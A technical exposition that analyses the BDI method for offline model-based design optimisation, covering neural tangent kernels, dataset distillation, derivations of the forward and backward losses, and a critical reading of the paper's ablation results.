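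When *β* is above zero, ridge regression with the NTK does not quite match the nested problem. The nested problem penalises the size of the weights, whereas the ridge regression in effect penalises their movement from their starting values, as Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They also find that weight decay, which penalises the size of the weights, and large learning rates break the correspondence between finite and infinite networks, even when the finite networks are wide.

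### From the architecture to the kernel

At infinite width the randomness of the starting weights averages out. The kernel then depends only on the network's depth, its activation function (the non-linear function that each unit applies) and the scale of its starting weights. Jacot and colleagues compute it layer by layer:

$$\Theta^{(L+1)}(x,x')=\Theta^{(L)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')+\Sigma^{(L+1)}(x,x')$$

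Σ is the product of a unit's outputs for the two designs, averaged over random weights, and Σ̇ is the same average for the slopes of the activation function. The first term on the right comes from training the lower layers, and the second comes from training the last layer. The recursion starts from the dot product *x*·*x*′.

Most networks for offline design use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For one hidden layer of ReLU units without bias terms, and two designs of length 1 at an angle *γ* to each other, the recursion gives, with a standard scaling,

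$$\Theta=\frac{\sin\gamma+2(\pi-\gamma)\cos\gamma}{\pi}$$

Two identical designs have a similarity of 2. The similarity falls to 0.94 when the angle between the designs is 60 degrees, to 0.32 at a right angle, and to 0 when they point in opposite directions. The ridge formula uses these similarities to compute the predictions of an infinitely wide network without building or training one.

### Distilling a dataset into a few points

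Dataset distillation is the task of replacing a large training set with a few synthetic examples that train a model nearly as well. It has the same nested structure as the search for a design, and Nguyen and colleagues use kernels to solve it. They call the small synthetic set the support set, (*X*_s, *y*_s), and the original data the target set, (*X*_t, *y*_t). Their loss is the error on the target set of a kernel model trained on the support set:

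$$\tfrac12\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{target set}}\big(y-\hat f_s(x)\big)^2$$

Here *f̂*_s is the kernel ridge prediction given above, with the support set as its training data and a penalty *λ* in place of *β*. The algorithm, Kernel Inducing Points, initialises the support set with real images or noise. In each round it draws random batches from both sets, computes the loss, and uses the gradient of the loss to update the support images. It can also learn the labels *y*_s, and it can draw a different kernel in each round so that the result does not depend on one architecture.

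A linear model shows how a few points can stand in for a large dataset. Suppose each design is described by two numbers, and ridge regression on a large dataset gives the weights (3, 4). The single design (1.2, 1.6) with a score of 10 produces the same weights when *λ* is zero, because the smallest weights that fit it are 10 × (1.2, 1.6)/4 = (3, 4). Neural kernels have far more features, so a small support set reproduces the original model only approximately.

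The approximation can still be good. With ten learned images, a kernel model with one hidden layer correctly classifies 89.3 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, ten learned images give 39.3 per cent accuracy and 500 give 52.1 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that matching their learned images would take tens to hundreds of times as many real ones.

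The learned images also help finite networks, though less. A network with one hidden layer reaches 49.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 1,000 learned images, against 35.4 per cent with 1,000 real ones. But with 100 learned images on MNIST, the kernel reaches 96.6 per cent and the corresponding finite network only 89.0 per cent, so some of what the images encode is specific to the kernel. Learning the labels as well often hurts transfer to finite networks, perhaps because the labels overfit to the kernel model.

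BDI adapts this loss by learning a single design and keeping its target score fixed. The design has to work outside the kernel model, in a laboratory or a simulator, so BDI also risks specialising it to the kernel.

### The cost of exact solutions

The table of similarities has one entry for each pair of training designs, and the time to solve the linear equations grows with the cube of the number of designs. For the 140,000 designs of the UTR task, the table has 19.6 billion entries and takes up 157 gigabytes in double precision. A model trained on a single design avoids this because its table is a single number, but BDI also uses a model trained on the whole dataset.

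Chen and colleagues solve the large system only once, since the dataset does not change during the search. This preparation took 0.1 minutes for the 3,200 Hopper designs, 4.1 minutes for TF Bind 8 and 64.5 minutes for UTR. The search took 8 to 94 minutes and was slow on Hopper and GFP despite their small datasets, probably because their designs are long. The whole procedure took at most about two and a half hours on ordinary processors, which is little compared with the cost of making and testing a real design.

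Kernels for more complex architectures take much more computation. The kernel for a convolutional network with pooling, a standard design for images that averages over positions, compares every pair of pixels in every pair of images. Lee and colleagues (2020) report that computing it for CIFAR-10 takes about 1,200 GPU hours. They also find that, in single precision, rounding errors become larger than the smallest eigenvalues of such kernels beyond about 10,000 examples. Chen and colleagues use a six-layer fully connected network, whose kernel takes far less computation.

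### Features that never adapt

The closed form exists because the features stay fixed, but fixed features are also its main weakness. An ordinary network can learn that three of a material's 86 numbers determine its critical temperature, and build features around them. The NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two designs and the angle between them, which treat all 86 numbers the same way. The training scores affect the weight each past design receives, but not which designs count as similar.

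In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison (2019) makes this objection to infinite networks that use Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. He argues that their fixed kernel prevents them from learning representations, and that they perform considerably worse than the best finite networks.

Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, study how the starting weights, the scaling of each layer and the learning rate should change as a network grows wider. They prove that whenever training is stable and changes the network in the infinite-width limit, either the last layer's features change during training or a fixed kernel describes the training, but never both. The scaling behind the NTK gives a fixed kernel, and so does the default scaling in common software once the learning rate is small enough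 for stability. They propose another scaling in which every layer learns as much as stability allows.

Word embeddings represent words as vectors so that similar words lie close together. The NTK's embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated the two groups. The feature-learning limit also outperformed the NTK and finite networks on word embeddings and on learning to recognise characters from a few examples. Both tasks depend heavily on good features, so they are a hard test for a fixed kernel, and a typical design task may be less demanding.

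A design method that uses the ridge formula cannot simply switch to the better limit, because the formula holds only for a fixed kernel. IOM, by contrast, works by training the surrogate's features, which the NTK would hold fixed.

### Kernels against finite networks on small datasets

Chen and colleagues justify the kernel partly by its accuracy on small datasets, citing *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019). Arora and colleagues tested classifiers on 90 small datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The NTK averaged 81.95 per cent accuracy, against 81.02 per cent for the corresponding finite networks and 81.56 per cent for random forests, an older method that combines many decision trees. The margin over the finite networks is consistent but small, and it did not exceed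 five percentage points on any dataset.

They also compared a convolutional version of the kernel with ResNet-34, a standard image network, on small samples of CIFAR-10. The kernel was more accurate with 320 images (36.6 against 33.2 per cent) and with 640 (42.6 against 41.7 per cent). With 1,280 images the network was slightly ahead, at 49.1 against 48.9 per cent. Even the smallest Design-Bench dataset, with 3,200 designs, is larger than these samples.

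Whether kernels beat finite networks seems to depend more on the type of network than on the number of examples. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that kernels beat finite fully connected networks with tuned learning rates and weight decay, but that finite convolutional networks with pooling beat the corresponding kernels. Averaging the predictions of several fully connected networks closed the gap, which suggests that the kernel's advantage came mostly from removing the randomness of the starting weights. Chen and colleagues also use a fully connected network, so this comparison favours their choice of a kernel. An ensemble of finite networks might predict equally well, but it would not provide the closed form.

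*Weighted Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) reports that kernels did much better than five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on ten UCI datasets, a larger gap than Arora and colleagues found. The size of the gap may therefore depend on the datasets and on how carefully the finite networks were tuned.

Recent papers are less favourable to infinite-width kernels. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) notes that attempts to apply the usual kernel to deep networks either lost accuracy or needed impractical starting weights. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) states that infinite-width kernels can perform quite poorly compared with finite networks because the kernels' features are fixed, and recommends kernels computed from finite networks instead. Both papers propose alternatives and base these criticisms on earlier comparisons, so they add little evidence about small tables of designs.

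These comparisons also measure accuracy on test examples much like the training data, whereas a design method needs accuracy on unfamiliar designs, where the NTK has the same problem as any other surrogate. For a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every number in a design doubles its similarity to every training design, and so doubles the predicted score. A positive prediction therefore rises without limit as the design moves away from the origin in the same direction, like the straight line in the toy problem.

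## The backward mapping from high-scoring designs to the data

BDI applies the ridge formula of the previous section twice. In the forward mapping, an infinitely wide network trained on the dataset predicts the score of the proposed design. In the backward mapping, a network of the same kind trained only on the proposed design predicts the scores in the dataset. Chen and colleagues search for a design that makes both predictions accurate. *Bidirectional Learning for Offline Model-based Optimization* explains that earlier methods try to bring the surrogate closer to the true score, whereas BDI constrains the design.

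### The losses and the search

Both mappings need the proposed design's score, but nobody has measured it, so BDI fixes one in advance. Chen and colleagues first standardise the dataset's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so an average design scores 0 and most score within a few units of 0. They then set the target score *y*_h to 10 for every task. The idea of a predefined score comes from reinforcement learning work that fixes the reward beforehand.

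The target of ten standard deviations above average is very high. The best available design scores 1.48 on this scale in TF Bind 8, 1.76 in Ant and 0.93 in D'Kitty. No design can reach the target in TF Bind 8, because the best possible sequence scores about 8.8. The target is less extreme in Hopper, the one exception, because the dataset already contains a design that scores 10.2.

The forward loss is the squared gap between the target and the score that the surrogate predicts for the proposed design:

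$$L_{\text{forward}}(x_h)=\Big(y_h-K(x_h,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}y\Big)^2$$

Reducing this loss moves the design in the same direction as gradient ascent on the surrogate. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 10 and reverse if it overshoots. The forward loss alone therefore has the same weakness as any surrogate.

The backward loss is a weighted average of the squared errors on the dataset:

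$$L_{\text{backward}}(x_h)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\left(y_i-\frac{k(x_i,x_h)}{k(x_h,x_h)+\beta}\,y_h\right)^2,\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\alpha y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha y_j}}$$

The fraction is the ridge formula for a training set of one design. Chen and colleagues added the weights *p*ᵢ to focus on the better designs in the dataset. At their settings the weights have almost no effect, so the backward loss is in practice a plain average. They use *α* = 0.001 for continuous tasks, which gives the best Superconductor design 0.3 per cent more weight than an average one, and the best Hopper design 1 per cent more. For DNA and protein sequences they use *α* = 0, which makes all the weights equal. *α* would have to be about 0.4 to give the best Ant design twice the weight of an average one.

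The search minimises half the sum of the two losses:

1. Standardise the scores and solve the ridge equations for the dataset once.
2. Take a design from the dataset as the starting value of *x*_h.
3. Compute both losses and their gradients with respect to *x*_h, and update *x*_h by one step of Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales the step for each component.
4. Repeat step 3 until 200 updates are complete, and return *x*_h.

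The search changes only the numbers that describe the design and keeps the network weights fixed. For a DNA or protein sequence, these numbers set the probability of each letter at each position, so that gradients can adjust them. Chen and colleagues set the ridge penalty *β* to 10⁻⁶, and the learning rate to 0.001 for continuous tasks and 0.1 for sequences. The search is deterministic once the starting design is fixed.

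### Why the backward mapping is not an inverse model

BDI's backward mapping predicts scores from designs, as the forward mapping does, but the training data and test data swap roles. It does not take a score and return a design, as the word "backward" may suggest.

| | Trained on | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mapping | the dataset | the proposed design | its score |
| Backward mapping | the proposed design and its target score | the designs in the dataset | their scores |
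| Inverse model | the dataset | a desired score | a design |

*Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (Kumar and Levine, 2019) trains an inverse model that maps a score to designs. Many designs can share a score, as *x* = 2 and *x* = 4 do in the toy problem, so the network also takes random noise as input, which lets it generate different designs for the same score. It is trained to match the distribution of designs in the dataset with that score. High scores matter most but are rare, and training only on the best designs would make the gradients very noisy. Kumar and Levine therefore give high scores more weight, but reduce the weight of scores that few designs have.

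To find a better design, they must give the network a target score, which may be higher than any in the dataset, and decide how high it can be. They train an ordinary surrogate separately and search for the target score and noise whose generated design has the highest predicted score, requiring that the prediction be close to the target and the noise be reasonably probable. If the prediction is far from the target, the target is probably too far from the data.

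Both methods use agreement between two models. Kumar and Levine train both models on the dataset and use their agreement to judge which scores they can safely request. In BDI, the second model depends on the candidate, so following the gradient of the disagreement can improve the design.

The inverse approach learns which designs are plausible because its generator imitates the dataset. Qian and colleagues group it with other methods that directly model the distribution of promising designs. Modelling this distribution gets harder as designs get longer, and Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods on the long Hopper designs to this difficulty. BDI has no generator, so it doesn't need a model of plausible designs. Chen and colleagues compare its backward mapping with a reinforcement-learning method that permits only actions like those in its dataset, but note that BDI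 can also produce designs outside the training distribution.

### How similar the design should be to each past design

The backward prediction for a past design *x*ᵢ is its similarity to the proposed design, relative to the proposed design's similarity to itself, multiplied by 10. The prediction is exactly right when

$$k(x_i,x_h)=\frac{y_i}{y_h}\,\big(k(x_h,x_h)+\beta\big)$$

so a past design with twice the score should be twice as similar to the proposal. Chen and colleagues conclude that the proposal tries to incorporate as many features of high-scoring designs as possible.

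But the formula requires only small similarities. The best available design in Ant scores 1.76, so its similarity to the proposal should be 18 per cent of the proposal's similarity to itself. The figure is 15 per cent in TF Bind 8 and 9 per cent in D'Kitty. If the proposal were a copy of the best Ant design, the backward mapping would predict a score of 10 for that design, with a squared error of 68. The backward loss is therefore high for proposals that are too similar to the data, and it can push the proposal away from the data at the start of the search.

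The backward mapping also can't predict the negative standardised scores of below-average designs, because the formula would need negative similarities to do so. The kernel of a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers is never negative. Each layer adds an average of products of ReLU outputs to the similarity. This average can't be negative, and from the second hidden layer on it outweighs any negative contribution from the layer below. BDI's network has six layers, so its backward predictions are always positive.

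The BDI paper does not mention that this sets a lower bound on the backward loss. The mean squared score is 1 after standardisation. If the scores are spread symmetrically around the average, below-average designs account for half of this, and the model's best prediction for them is almost 0. The loss then cannot fall below 0.5, while a model that predicted 0 for every design would have a loss of 1.

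### Which designs satisfy both losses

Chen and colleagues analyse only the backward loss. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, shows what the forward and backward losses require together. It uses feature vectors instead of similarities, ignores *β*, and assumes that the forward model fits the dataset exactly, as an infinitely wide network normally does when *β* is tiny.

Let *ψ*(*x*) be the feature vector behind the kernel, and let *w* be the weight vector of the forward model, so that *w*·*ψ*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every design in the dataset. The forward loss is zero when

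$$w\cdot\psi(x_h)=y_h$$

The backward model has its own weight vector, *v*, which is the shortest vector that gives the proposed design a score of *y*_h:

$$v=\frac{y_h\,\psi(x_h)}{|\psi(x_h)|^2}$$

Up to a scale factor, then, the design's own features serve as the regression weights. Because *y*ᵢ = *w*·*ψ*(*x*ᵢ), the backward loss compares the two weight vectors on the data:

$$L_{\text{backward}}=\sum_i p_i\,\big((w-v)\cdot\psi(x_i)\big)^2$$

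It is zero when *v* = *w* + *r*, where *r* is perpendicular to the features of every design in the dataset. The vector *w* is a weighted sum of those features, so *r* is perpendicular to *w* as well. Solving the definition of *v* for the design's features gives *ψ*(*x*_h) = *y*_h*v*/|*v*|², and the forward prediction is then

$$w\cdot\psi(x_h)=y_h\,\frac{|w|^2}{|w|^2+|r|^2}$$

This equals the target only if *r* is zero. Both losses therefore reach zero at a single feature vector:

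$$\psi(x_h)=\frac{y_h\,w}{|w|^2}$$

It is also the shortest feature vector that reaches the target score, because any vector *ψ* with *w*·*ψ* = *y*_h has length at least *y*_h/|*w*|.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for their dataset distillation method with a linear kernel. For a small enough ridge penalty and almost any starting point, gradient descent converges to synthetic examples whose ridge weights are also least-squares weights for the original data. When the model predicts a single number, one example is enough. They place no constraints on the example, whereas BDI also requires the forward model to predict a score of 10 for the design.

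Their proof also shows that the backward loss does not uniquely determine the length of the feature vector. With a ridge penalty *β*, feature vectors of length *s* and *β*/*s* in the same direction give identical weights. At BDI's *β* of 10⁻⁶, vectors of length 10 and 0.0000001 in the same direction would have the same backward loss. The forward loss separates them, since the shorter vector has a predicted score of almost zero.

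### A three-feature example

Suppose the dataset has three designs with features (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and scores 1, −1 and 0. The forward model's weights are *w* = (1, 0, 0). The first feature raises the score, the second makes no difference, and the third is zero in every design. With a target score of 10 and the three designs weighted equally, five candidates compare as follows.

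| Candidate's features | Forward prediction | Forward loss | Backward weights *v* | Backward predictions | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 10 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (10, 0, 10) | 10 | 0 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.167 |
| (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 25 | (1, 0, 1) | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| (20, 0, 0) | 20 | 100 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.167 |

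The forward loss is zero for (10, 0, 0), (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 10), so it cannot distinguish a design that has only the useful feature from one that also has a large amount of another. This matters in a real design space because changing one number in a design usually changes many features, so a search for a higher prediction also brings in other features.

The backward loss distinguishes the three designs. Training only on (10, 10, 0) doesn't reveal which of the two features produced the high score, so the model weights them equally and predicts 0.5 for the past design (0, 1, 0), which scored 0. Training only on (10, 0, 10) likewise gives half the weight to the third feature, which halves the predictions for the other two past designs.

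The backward loss is zero at (5, 0, 5), even though half of that design comes from a feature that was never tested in the dataset. Among mixtures of the first and third features, the designs with zero backward loss form a circle through (0, 0, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (10, 0, 0), and those with zero forward loss form a straight line that touches the circle only at (10, 0, 0). Both losses must therefore be zero to rule out features that the dataset does not support.

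The example also shows that the backward loss is a poor measure of risk. Adding one unit of the second feature, to make (10, 1, 0), gives a backward loss of 0.0033, but adding one unit of the third feature gives 0.000065, about fifty times less. Yet the dataset shows that the second feature is harmless, and it contains no information about the third. A designer worried about out-of-distribution errors would want the larger penalty on the third feature.

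Standard statistics has a quantity that does rank them that way. It is the squared length of the part of *ψ*(*x*_h) that no combination of past designs can reproduce:

$$k(x_h,x_h)-K(x_h,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x_h)$$

A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model built on the same kernel, gives this quantity as the variance of its prediction. The variance is 0 for (10, 1, 0) and 1 for (10, 0, 1).

The requirement is also weaker if BDI searches for several designs at once. Take the pair (10, 10, 0) and (10, −10, 0), both with a target of 10. The shortest weight vector that fits both is (1, 0, 0), so the pair has zero backward loss, although each design alone has a loss of 0.25. The second feature is still present in each design, but its effects cancel when the two are fitted together. This may help to explain why Chen and colleagues generally got worse results when they searched for several designs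 together, and why they search for only one. They give a similar explanation, that the other designs also contribute to the backward predictions, so the search puts less information from the dataset into any single design.

### How far the design can move

In the three-feature example, the features of the ideal design are ten times as large as any in the dataset. If we raise the target to 100, then (100, 0, 0) has zero loss in both directions. For any candidate that already satisfies the forward loss, *v* is the projection of *w* onto the candidate's feature vector, which depends on that vector's direction but not its length. The backward loss therefore does not limit how far the design extrapolates along *w*. The candidate (20, 0, 0) has a positive backward loss only because the user chose a target of 10.

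In the toy problem, the past designs *x* = 0, 1 and 2 have standardised scores of −1.31, 0.20 and 1.11. A standardised target of 10 corresponds to a true score of about 37, but the highest possible score is 9. The model here is a straight line with the two features 1 and *x* − 1.

| Design *x* | Forward prediction | Forward loss | Backward predictions | Backward loss | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
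| 2 | 1.21 | 77.2 | 0, 5, 10 | 34.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 57.4 | −2, 2, 6 | 9.2 | 9 |
| 9.25 | 10 | 0 | −1.05, 0.14, 1.34 | 0.04 | −30 |

Both losses are far lower at *x* = 9.25, where the true score is −30, than at the true peak. The backward loss there is close to 0.02, the lowest possible for any straight line on these data. A higher target would lower it further, because the constant feature 1 makes up a smaller share of the feature vector as the design moves away. A user therefore can't rely on the backward loss to detect that the target is too high.

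A ReLU network has the same problem as the line, because its predictions can also rise without limit. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that outside the range of the data, a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin. Its experiments show the same behaviour for networks of other depths and widths.

BDI's search settings, unlike its losses, limit how far a design can move. Adam changes each number in the design by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the size of the gradient. In continuous tasks the learning rate is 0.001, so 200 steps can change each number by only about 0.2. For the 60 numbers of an Ant design, that is a total distance of at most about 1.5. The final design therefore stays near the starting design, for the same reason that it does in gradient ascent with a few small steps. For sequences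 the learning rate is a hundred times higher, so the settings barely limit how far the design can move.

### Designs with the ideal feature vector

The derivation assumes that the search can choose any vector *ψ*(*x*_h), but BDI can only choose *x*_h, and the network's architecture then determines the features. For the line in the toy problem, the ideal vector has a constant feature of 0, but every real design has a constant feature of 1, so even the best candidate leaves some backward loss.

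*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) proves that the kernel of a ReLU network without bias terms grows in proportion to each input, so scaling a design can give its feature vector any length the target requires. The direction is harder to match, because a design has finitely many numbers to adjust and an infinitely wide network has infinitely many features.

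*Provable and Efficient Dataset Distillation for Kernel Ridge Regression*, by Chen, Huang and Weng, shows that in many settings one synthetic point per class is necessary and sufficient to replace a dataset. One point can be enough in BDI too, provided that some design has the ideal features. *On the Size and Approximation Error of Distilled Sets* (2023) studies kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, and approximates them with a finite number of random features. It proves that a small set of real inputs can reproduce the original solution, but the size of the set grows in proportion to the number of features. Fewer points might be enough, but this result gives little reason to expect that a single real design will be.

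In BDI, no design can reach the ideal vector. That vector would need a similarity of *y*_h*y*ᵢ/|*w*|² to each past design, which is negative for every design that scores below average. The similarities in BDI's deep ReLU kernel are always positive, so no design in any of the tasks can bring both losses to zero, and the search can only find a compromise between them.

The compromise between the two mappings depends on the relative sizes of their losses. A forward prediction of 9 instead of 10 adds 1 to the forward loss, and a model that predicts 0 for every past design has a backward loss of about 1. If the backward loss can fall only to about 0.5, the search can reduce it by at most about 0.5, which equals the forward loss of a prediction 0.7 below the target. The backward mapping then mainly affects which design the search chooses among those whose predictions are already close to the target.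 It has more influence near the data, where the backward loss can be as large as the forward loss.

Chen and colleagues weight the losses equally because the two terms are symmetric. Several of them later dropped equal weighting in *Bidirectional Learning for Offline Model-based Biological Sequence Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where they describe the forward mapping as exploitation and the backward mapping as a constraint, and train an auxiliary model to learn the weight of each.

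## What experiments show about the backward mapping

The derivation in the previous section implies that the backward mapping mainly affects which design BDI picks among those with similar predicted scores. To measure how much this helps, Chen and colleagues removed one part of BDI at a time and repeated the search on seven Design-Bench tasks.

### Removing one part at a time

Two of the paper's tests each drop one of the two losses. Another replaces the infinitely wide network with a finite one, so the backward mapping has to use the one-step approximation to training. The last keeps the ridge formula but replaces the NTK with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a standard similarity measure that depends only on the distance between two designs. The table gives the normalised score of the best of 128 designs, averaged over eight runs, with the spread between runs.

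| Task | Full BDI | No backward loss | No forward loss | Finite network | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.520 ± 0.005 | 0.502 ± 0.007 | 0.511 ± 0.007 | 0.450 ± 0.036 | 0.510 ± 0.012 |
| Ant | 0.962 ± 0.000 | 0.933 ± 0.000 | 0.914 ± 0.000 | 0.861 ± 0.019 | 0.927 ± 0.000 |
| D'Kitty | 0.941 ± 0.000 | 0.942 ± 0.001 | 0.920 ± 0.000 | 0.929 ± 0.010 | 0.938 ± 0.008 |
| Hopper | 1.989 ± 0.050 | 1.821 ± 0.223 | 1.935 ± 0.553 | 0.503 ± 0.039 | 0.965 ± 0.103 |
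| GFP | 0.864 ± 0.000 | 0.864 ± 0.000 | 0.860 ± 0.004 | 0.252 ± 0.354 | 0.862 ± 0.003 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.973 ± 0.000 | 0.973 ± 0.000 | 0.984 ± 0.000 | 0.958 ± 0.025 | 0.925 ± 0.000 |
| UTR | 0.760 ± 0.000 | 0.777 ± 0.000 | 0.636 ± 0.000 | 0.699 ± 0.009 | 0.738 ± 0.000 |

Removing the backward loss lowers the score on Superconductor, Ant and Hopper, which all have continuous designs. It hardly changes the score on D'Kitty, GFP and TF Bind 8, and raises it on UTR. Chen and colleagues defend the backward loss on UTR by pointing to the median candidate, which scores 0.664 with the loss and 0.649 without.

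The spreads across runs understate the uncertainty. The search is deterministic, so Chen and colleagues produced eight runs by shifting each starting design slightly along the gradient of a separately trained network. A spread of 0.000 means that these small shifts do not change the outcome. It does not measure variation from other sources, such as a different sample of past designs.

The paper calls the reported spread a standard error in one place and a standard deviation in others. It must be a standard deviation, because a standard error of 0.354 over eight GFP runs would imply a standard deviation of 1.0, which is impossible for scores between roughly 0 and 0.87. The gain of 0.168 from the backward loss on Hopper is therefore about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence that the loss helps there.

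Dropping the forward loss reduces performance more than dropping the backward loss on UTR, Ant and D'Kitty, and less on Superconductor and Hopper. On TF Bind 8, dropping the forward loss gives the best result of all. A search guided only by the backward loss still finds good designs, although it doesn't use a surrogate fitted to the dataset. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a zero backward loss requires the proposal's features to line up with the forward model's weights, except in directions that the dataset doesn't cover. The two losses partly duplicate each other, so removing either one usually reduces performance only a little.

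Replacing the kernel with a finite network lowers the score on every task, by far the most on Hopper and GFP. The GFP results look like a mixture of successes and complete failures, since two runs scoring 0.864 and six scoring about 0.05 would give almost exactly the reported mean and spread. The finite network does relatively well on TF Bind 8, where designs are only eight letters long, which fits the authors' view that the one-step approximation hurts long designs most.

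This test changes both the forward and backward models, so it doesn't show which one caused the damage. Plain gradient ascent on a finite network helps separate their effects because it has no backward mapping. It scored 0.989 on Hopper and 0.864 on GFP, so the approximate backward mapping probably hurt performance more than it helped on these two tasks.

The same baseline lets us divide BDI's improvement between the kernel and the backward loss. On Ant, plain ascent on a finite network scored 0.764, the kernel without the backward loss scored 0.933, and the full method scored 0.962, so the kernel accounts for 0.169 of the 0.198 gain. It accounts for 0.832 of the 1.000 gain on Hopper and for the whole gain on TF Bind 8, where the score rose from 0.491 to 0.973. The backward loss contributes about half of the gain only on Superconductor, where the whole gain is 0.037. Plain ascent also used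 different search settings, which may explain part of the difference, but the infinite-width kernel seems to account for most of the improvement.

The RBF kernel also has a closed form. Its scores are within 0.05 of the NTK's on every task except Hopper, where it scores below the best past design. This may be because RBF similarities are close to zero at large distances, which are common among designs of 5,126 numbers.

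Preparation takes 64.5 minutes for UTR, about 16 times as long as for TF Bind 8, which has roughly a quarter as many designs. Growth with the square of the dataset's size would make it 18 times as long, and growth with the cube 77 times. Most of the time therefore probably still goes to building the table of similarities, which grows with the square. Memory is likely to become the limit before time does, since a million designs would need a table of eight terabytes.

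### How close the proposals stay to the data

Chen and colleagues also measured the average NTK similarity between the proposals and the high-scoring designs in the dataset. On Ant, it was 0.0739 with only the forward loss, 0.0808 with only the backward loss and 0.0752 with both. On TF Bind 8, it was 0.2395, 0.3570 and 0.2646, respectively. They conclude that the forward mapping explores while the backward mapping keeps the design close to the data.

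The order supports this account, but the forward loss dominates, since the combined search ended only about a fifth of the way from the forward-only result to the backward-only result on both tasks. The measurement is also flawed because the NTK of a ReLU network grows with the length of the design vector, so a higher similarity may mean a larger design instead of a closer one. Similarity also doesn't predict the score. The backward-only designs were the most similar to the data on both tasks, but they scored lowest of the three on Ant and highest on TF Bind 8.

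### Targets, weights and stopping points

BDI assigns every proposal a target score of 10, and Chen and colleagues also tried 5, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They describe BDI as robust to this choice, and no target ruins the search on any task. But changing the target affected the score more than removing the backward loss did, on every task where removing that loss had an effect.

| Task | Score with target 10 | Range over all six targets | Change on removing the backward loss |
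|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.524 | 0.501 to 0.526 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 0.962 | 0.884 to 0.965 | −0.029 |
| D'Kitty | 0.941 | 0.935 to 0.941 | +0.001 |
| Hopper | 1.989 | 1.692 to 2.444 | −0.168 |
| GFP | 0.864 | 0.864 throughout | 0.000 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.973 | 0.956 to 0.973 | 0.000 |
| UTR | 0.760 | 0.711 to 0.760 | +0.017 |

The target score is a poor predictor of the score a design will reach. With a target of 5, the best TF Bind 8 design scored 8.4 on the standardised scale and the best Hopper design scored 19.8. With a target of 30, the best D'Kitty design scored 1.2. The method's insensitivity to the target probably comes from Adam, which rescales each step so that the design moves about the same distance however large the gradient is.

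Chen and colleagues also varied the weight of the backward loss on Ant and TF Bind 8. On Ant, a weight of zero gave 0.933, and eight weights between 0.5 and 2 gave scores from 0.938 to 0.970, with an average of 0.951. The gain is consistent but small and uneven. Raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.944, a drop nearly as large as the one from the default weight to zero. On TF Bind 8, every weight gave 0.973.

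Two further tests, both on Ant, are less informative. The weight parameter *α*, which favours better past designs, made little difference, but even the largest value tested gives the best past design only 0.7 per cent more weight than an average one. BDI reached good designs early in the search and their quality remained stable up to step 200, so a user need not guess when to stop.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed target with plain maximisation of the predicted score. In the appendix, the row with these results seems to follow a different column order from its headings. As printed, it gives Superconductor a score of 1.830, more than three times what any method in the paper achieved on that task. The values become plausible if they follow the order of the main results, with continuous tasks first:

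| | Superconductor | Ant | D'Kitty | Hopper | GFP | TF Bind 8 | UTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximisation, reordered | 0.520 | 0.911 | 0.937 | 1.830 | 0.864 | 0.956 | 0.734 |
| BDI | 0.520 | 0.962 | 0.941 | 1.989 | 0.864 | 0.973 | 0.760 |

In this order, maximisation ties with BDI on two tasks and does worse on five, which agrees with the authors' remark that it is generally worse. They suggest that a fixed target helps because both mappings then use the same score.

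### Searching for several designs at once

BDI normally searches for a single design from each starting point. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of using several designs. The first takes a past design, creates others from it by gradient ascent, optimises them all together, and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The second optimises one design alongside past designs that stay fixed and keep their true scores. The table shows the results with two designs.

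| Task | Best past design | One design | Two, both optimised | Two, one fixed | One design, no backward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.520 | 0.502 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.962 | 0.323 | 0.169 | 0.933 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.941 | 0.717 | 0.721 | 0.942 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.989 | 1.412 | 1.378 | 1.821 |
| GFP | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.779 | 0.973 |
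| UTR | 0.593 | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.728 | 0.777 |

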